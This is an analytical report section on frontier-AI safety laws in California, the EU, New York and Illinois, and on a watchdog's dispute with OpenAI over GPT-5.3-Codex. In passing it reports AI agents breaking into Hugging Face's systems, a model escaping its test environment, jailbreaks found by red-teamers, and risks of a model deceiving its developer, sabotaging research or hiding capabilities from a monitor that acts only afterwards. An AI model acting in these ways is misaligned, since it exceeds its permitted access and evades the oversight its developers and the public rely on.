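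## Laws that require safety documents before release

No law made Anthropic restrict Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety report by the day they release a new model. The European Union, New York and Illinois have passed related laws. These laws make developers produce safety documents earlier, but they do much less to make the safeguards adequate. California also doesn't require developers to publish a report on a model until they release it outside the company.

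### What must exist before a release

| Law | Main duties | Timing | Penalty | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model | Since January 2026; the report is due by the day of release | Up to $1 million per violation | The framework must cover it, and the state receives confidential summaries |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Manage systemic risks; companies that sign the code give regulators a safety framework | Enforceable since August 2026 | Fines | Covered in some cases, as OpenAI applies the rules |
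| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; file disclosures; report incidents | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The framework must govern development |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; undergo a yearly outside audit | From January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations | The framework must cover it, and the state receives regular summaries |

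SB 53 covers "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties. Their frameworks must address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the safeguards based on those thresholds, the protection of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

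A large developer must also publish its report on a new or substantially modified model "before, or concurrently with" the release. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

The company does not need permission to release the model, and it can publish the report at the same time, so outsiders may have no time to study the report before the release. California's bill also "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to an analysis for the State Assembly, so a company that honestly described weak tests would probably comply.

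The European rules require more of a safety framework's content than California's law does, but unlike California's, they don't require the developer to publish it. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning harm on a scale that could affect society as a whole. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, which obliges it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. One criterion, described in METR's comparison of frameworks, is that the framework must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one the model has not reached. California has no equivalent requirement.

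New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, according to Davis Polk (2026), signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Between the two signings, lawmakers replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

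Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor can catch a company breaking its own framework, but an undemanding framework makes the audit easy to pass. Illinois also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026), while California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

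Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer their models in all of them. The fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that counts as large, whereas Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its annual revenue. A company could face several fines at once, but in California only the attorney general can bring the case.

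### How SB 53 would have applied to earlier cases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, three weeks before publishing its model card. Had SB 53 been in force, and assuming the model was above the law's computing threshold, Google would have had to publish safety documents by 25 March. The law exempts access that a developer gives mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so Google might have argued that an "experimental" release qualified, but that would be hard to maintain for a model open to the whole public.

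OpenAI said it published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. Under SB 53, that reason would also have needed better support. The law defines frontier models by computing power, so a company cannot avoid the label by pointing to a stronger model it already sells.

SB 53 would have allowed other practices. For example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The law gives a company 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification, so a company could weaken a rule and release a model under the weaker version before explaining the change.

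The law did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its definitions help to explain why. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
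- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems but injured nobody, and the damage fell far short of the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Even a broader definition might not have led to earlier disclosure, because OpenAI revealed its role eight days after the attack ended, well within California's 15-day limit.

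SB 53 covers internal deployment mainly through confidential reports to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn of a danger from them before release, but the public will not.

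### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had caught xAI missing its deadline, made the first public accusation under the law. It accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had released the programming model on 5 February 2026, and it was the first that the company treated as "High" for hacking under the framework. Nolan (2026) covered the claim in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

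OpenAI did have safeguards against misuse by customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for dangerous requests and identity checks for people who often used the riskiest functions. However, in 1,375 hours of work, OpenAI's red-teamers found six jailbreaks that worked on every forbidden request in a test set. The company decided that these did not justify delaying the launch.

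The Midas Project complained about a different danger, that the model itself might deceive its developer, sabotage research or hide its capabilities. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use did not meet its framework's standard for this danger. The monitor reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, so it could not stop harm as it happened. The dispute was therefore about whether the framework required these safeguards at all.

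OpenAI argued that it did not. The company called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined "High" hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

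Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was weak, because the company admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. According to the system card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. That is some evidence of long-range autonomy but not proof, since the centre's own experts may have been guiding the work.

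OpenAI also treated two uncertainties differently. It could not rule out that the model was "High" for hacking, so it applied the matching safeguards. It could not measure autonomy well either, but decided that the lack of evidence allowed it to omit the safeguards for that risk. Anthropic took the first approach with Claude Opus 4.

The timing weakens OpenAI's case further. OpenAI published its explanation of the wording in the system card, on the day of the release. The Midas Project argued that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before the release. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the developer is explaining an old rule or making a new one to fit its product.

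California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding on the claim appears to be public. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but its text has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. The state did sue OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but it relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

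### Whether enforceable promises become weaker

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing an undemanding one. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to remove any promise the company might later want to break. Stelling and colleagues point out that it also remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

OpenAI's plans for its Preparedness Framework fit this concern. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, before the Midas Project complained, the company said it would make its narrower meaning explicit in future versions. OpenAI may have intended that meaning all along, but the planned wording would require less than critics thought the framework already did.

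Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" for laws such as SB 53, separate from its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In criticisms that thezvi lists, Calvin calls this framework a weaker alternative, the first of its kind at any company, and objects that it contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments".

If Calvin is right, Anthropic may still be complying with SB 53, because the law requires a developer to describe how it approaches the risks of internal use, and a description need not contain a promise. If California enforces the compliance framework and not the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could also break a promise found only in the policy without being fined for breaking its framework.

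SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and this prohibition is not limited to the framework. Anthropic could drop a voluntary promise, but it could not lawfully claim to be keeping a promise that it was breaking.

According to thezvi's summary, Dario Amodei defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. That defence has some merit, because with only one document, Anthropic's safest course would have been to cut its policy down to what it could guarantee, and the public would no longer have seen its more ambitious goals. But people who read the better-known policy will overestimate what the state can enforce.

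It is hard to say how much legal liability has weakened companies' promises overall. Anthropic's largest retreat, from its promise to pause, was in its voluntary policy, and the company attributed it to competition and the lack of government action. Before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments that weakened without clear justification. A large developer that materially weakens its framework must now publish a reason, which Anthropic already did but some other companies did not.

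### Which rules followed an incident

Legislators began work on the main laws before the test incidents of 2026. A California legislator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by the end of May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July, according to Skadden, or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), days before the attack on Hugging Face.

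SB 53's findings support the view that California was trying to prevent future harm. They cite no particular accident and describe hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers that advanced models "could" pose. They do identify incomplete reporting as an existing problem, since the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks but not all gave consistent and sufficient information.

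California's legislature passed SB 53 before the dangers it feared had occurred, but after AI companies had already adopted the practice that the law made mandatory. SB 53 took effect three years and a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was also late by the stricter test that a law should be in force before the conduct it governs begins. Among the recent European rules, the ban on AI-generated intimate imagery is the clearest example of a provision prompted by an incident.

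The July attack had more influence on what companies asked of legislators. OpenAI had opposed the first version of California's law, and in 2025 it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to warn against burdening smaller firms with rules meant for large ones. After the attack, it asked California to toughen SB 53. A critic told Fortune (2026) that requiring companies to monitor models throughout development would mean more staff, technology and committees, and could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from new competitors.

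The safety argument and the suspicion of commercial motives are both reasonable. The attack showed that a serious incident could fall outside the law, and OpenAI was asking for rules about a stage of development where it had just failed. A large company can also afford to comply more easily than a small one. California could limit the harm to competition by applying any new duties only to companies above its existing revenue threshold, but a small developer with a capable hacking model would then be exempt.

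### The White House accord and the November proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord came after the summer's incidents and nine days after another OpenAI model escaped its test environment. But it also followed Amodei's call for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he writes that the accord advocated similar steps.

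If the companies appoint auditors promptly, the accord will bring outside checks more than a year before Illinois requires them. But the accord has no legal force, so no regulator can fine the companies if they don't. Similarly, nobody could penalise companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework.

On 30 November Amodei went beyond voluntary promises and outlined five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed of AI-driven research, and a managed pace for the whole field. Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models. The speed limits would apply before release. They include the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help build its successors, which a company would have to observe even if it never sold the model.

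A federal law could also replace state rules instead of adding to them. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, leaked that autumn, would have overridden significant parts of state law. thezvi thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so the value of Amodei's proposal depends partly on which state duties it would leave in place.

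Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal within hours. As Infocom describes it, they want common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its model passed one of these limits. In August, by contrast, OpenAI learned that Astra might be "Critical" by testing a model it already had, and it was still working out the necessary security standards afterwards.

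Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. They also need a way to tell when a model is approaching a limit. OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

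Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without getting closer to a limit based on perplexity alone. OpenAI's published figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot check.
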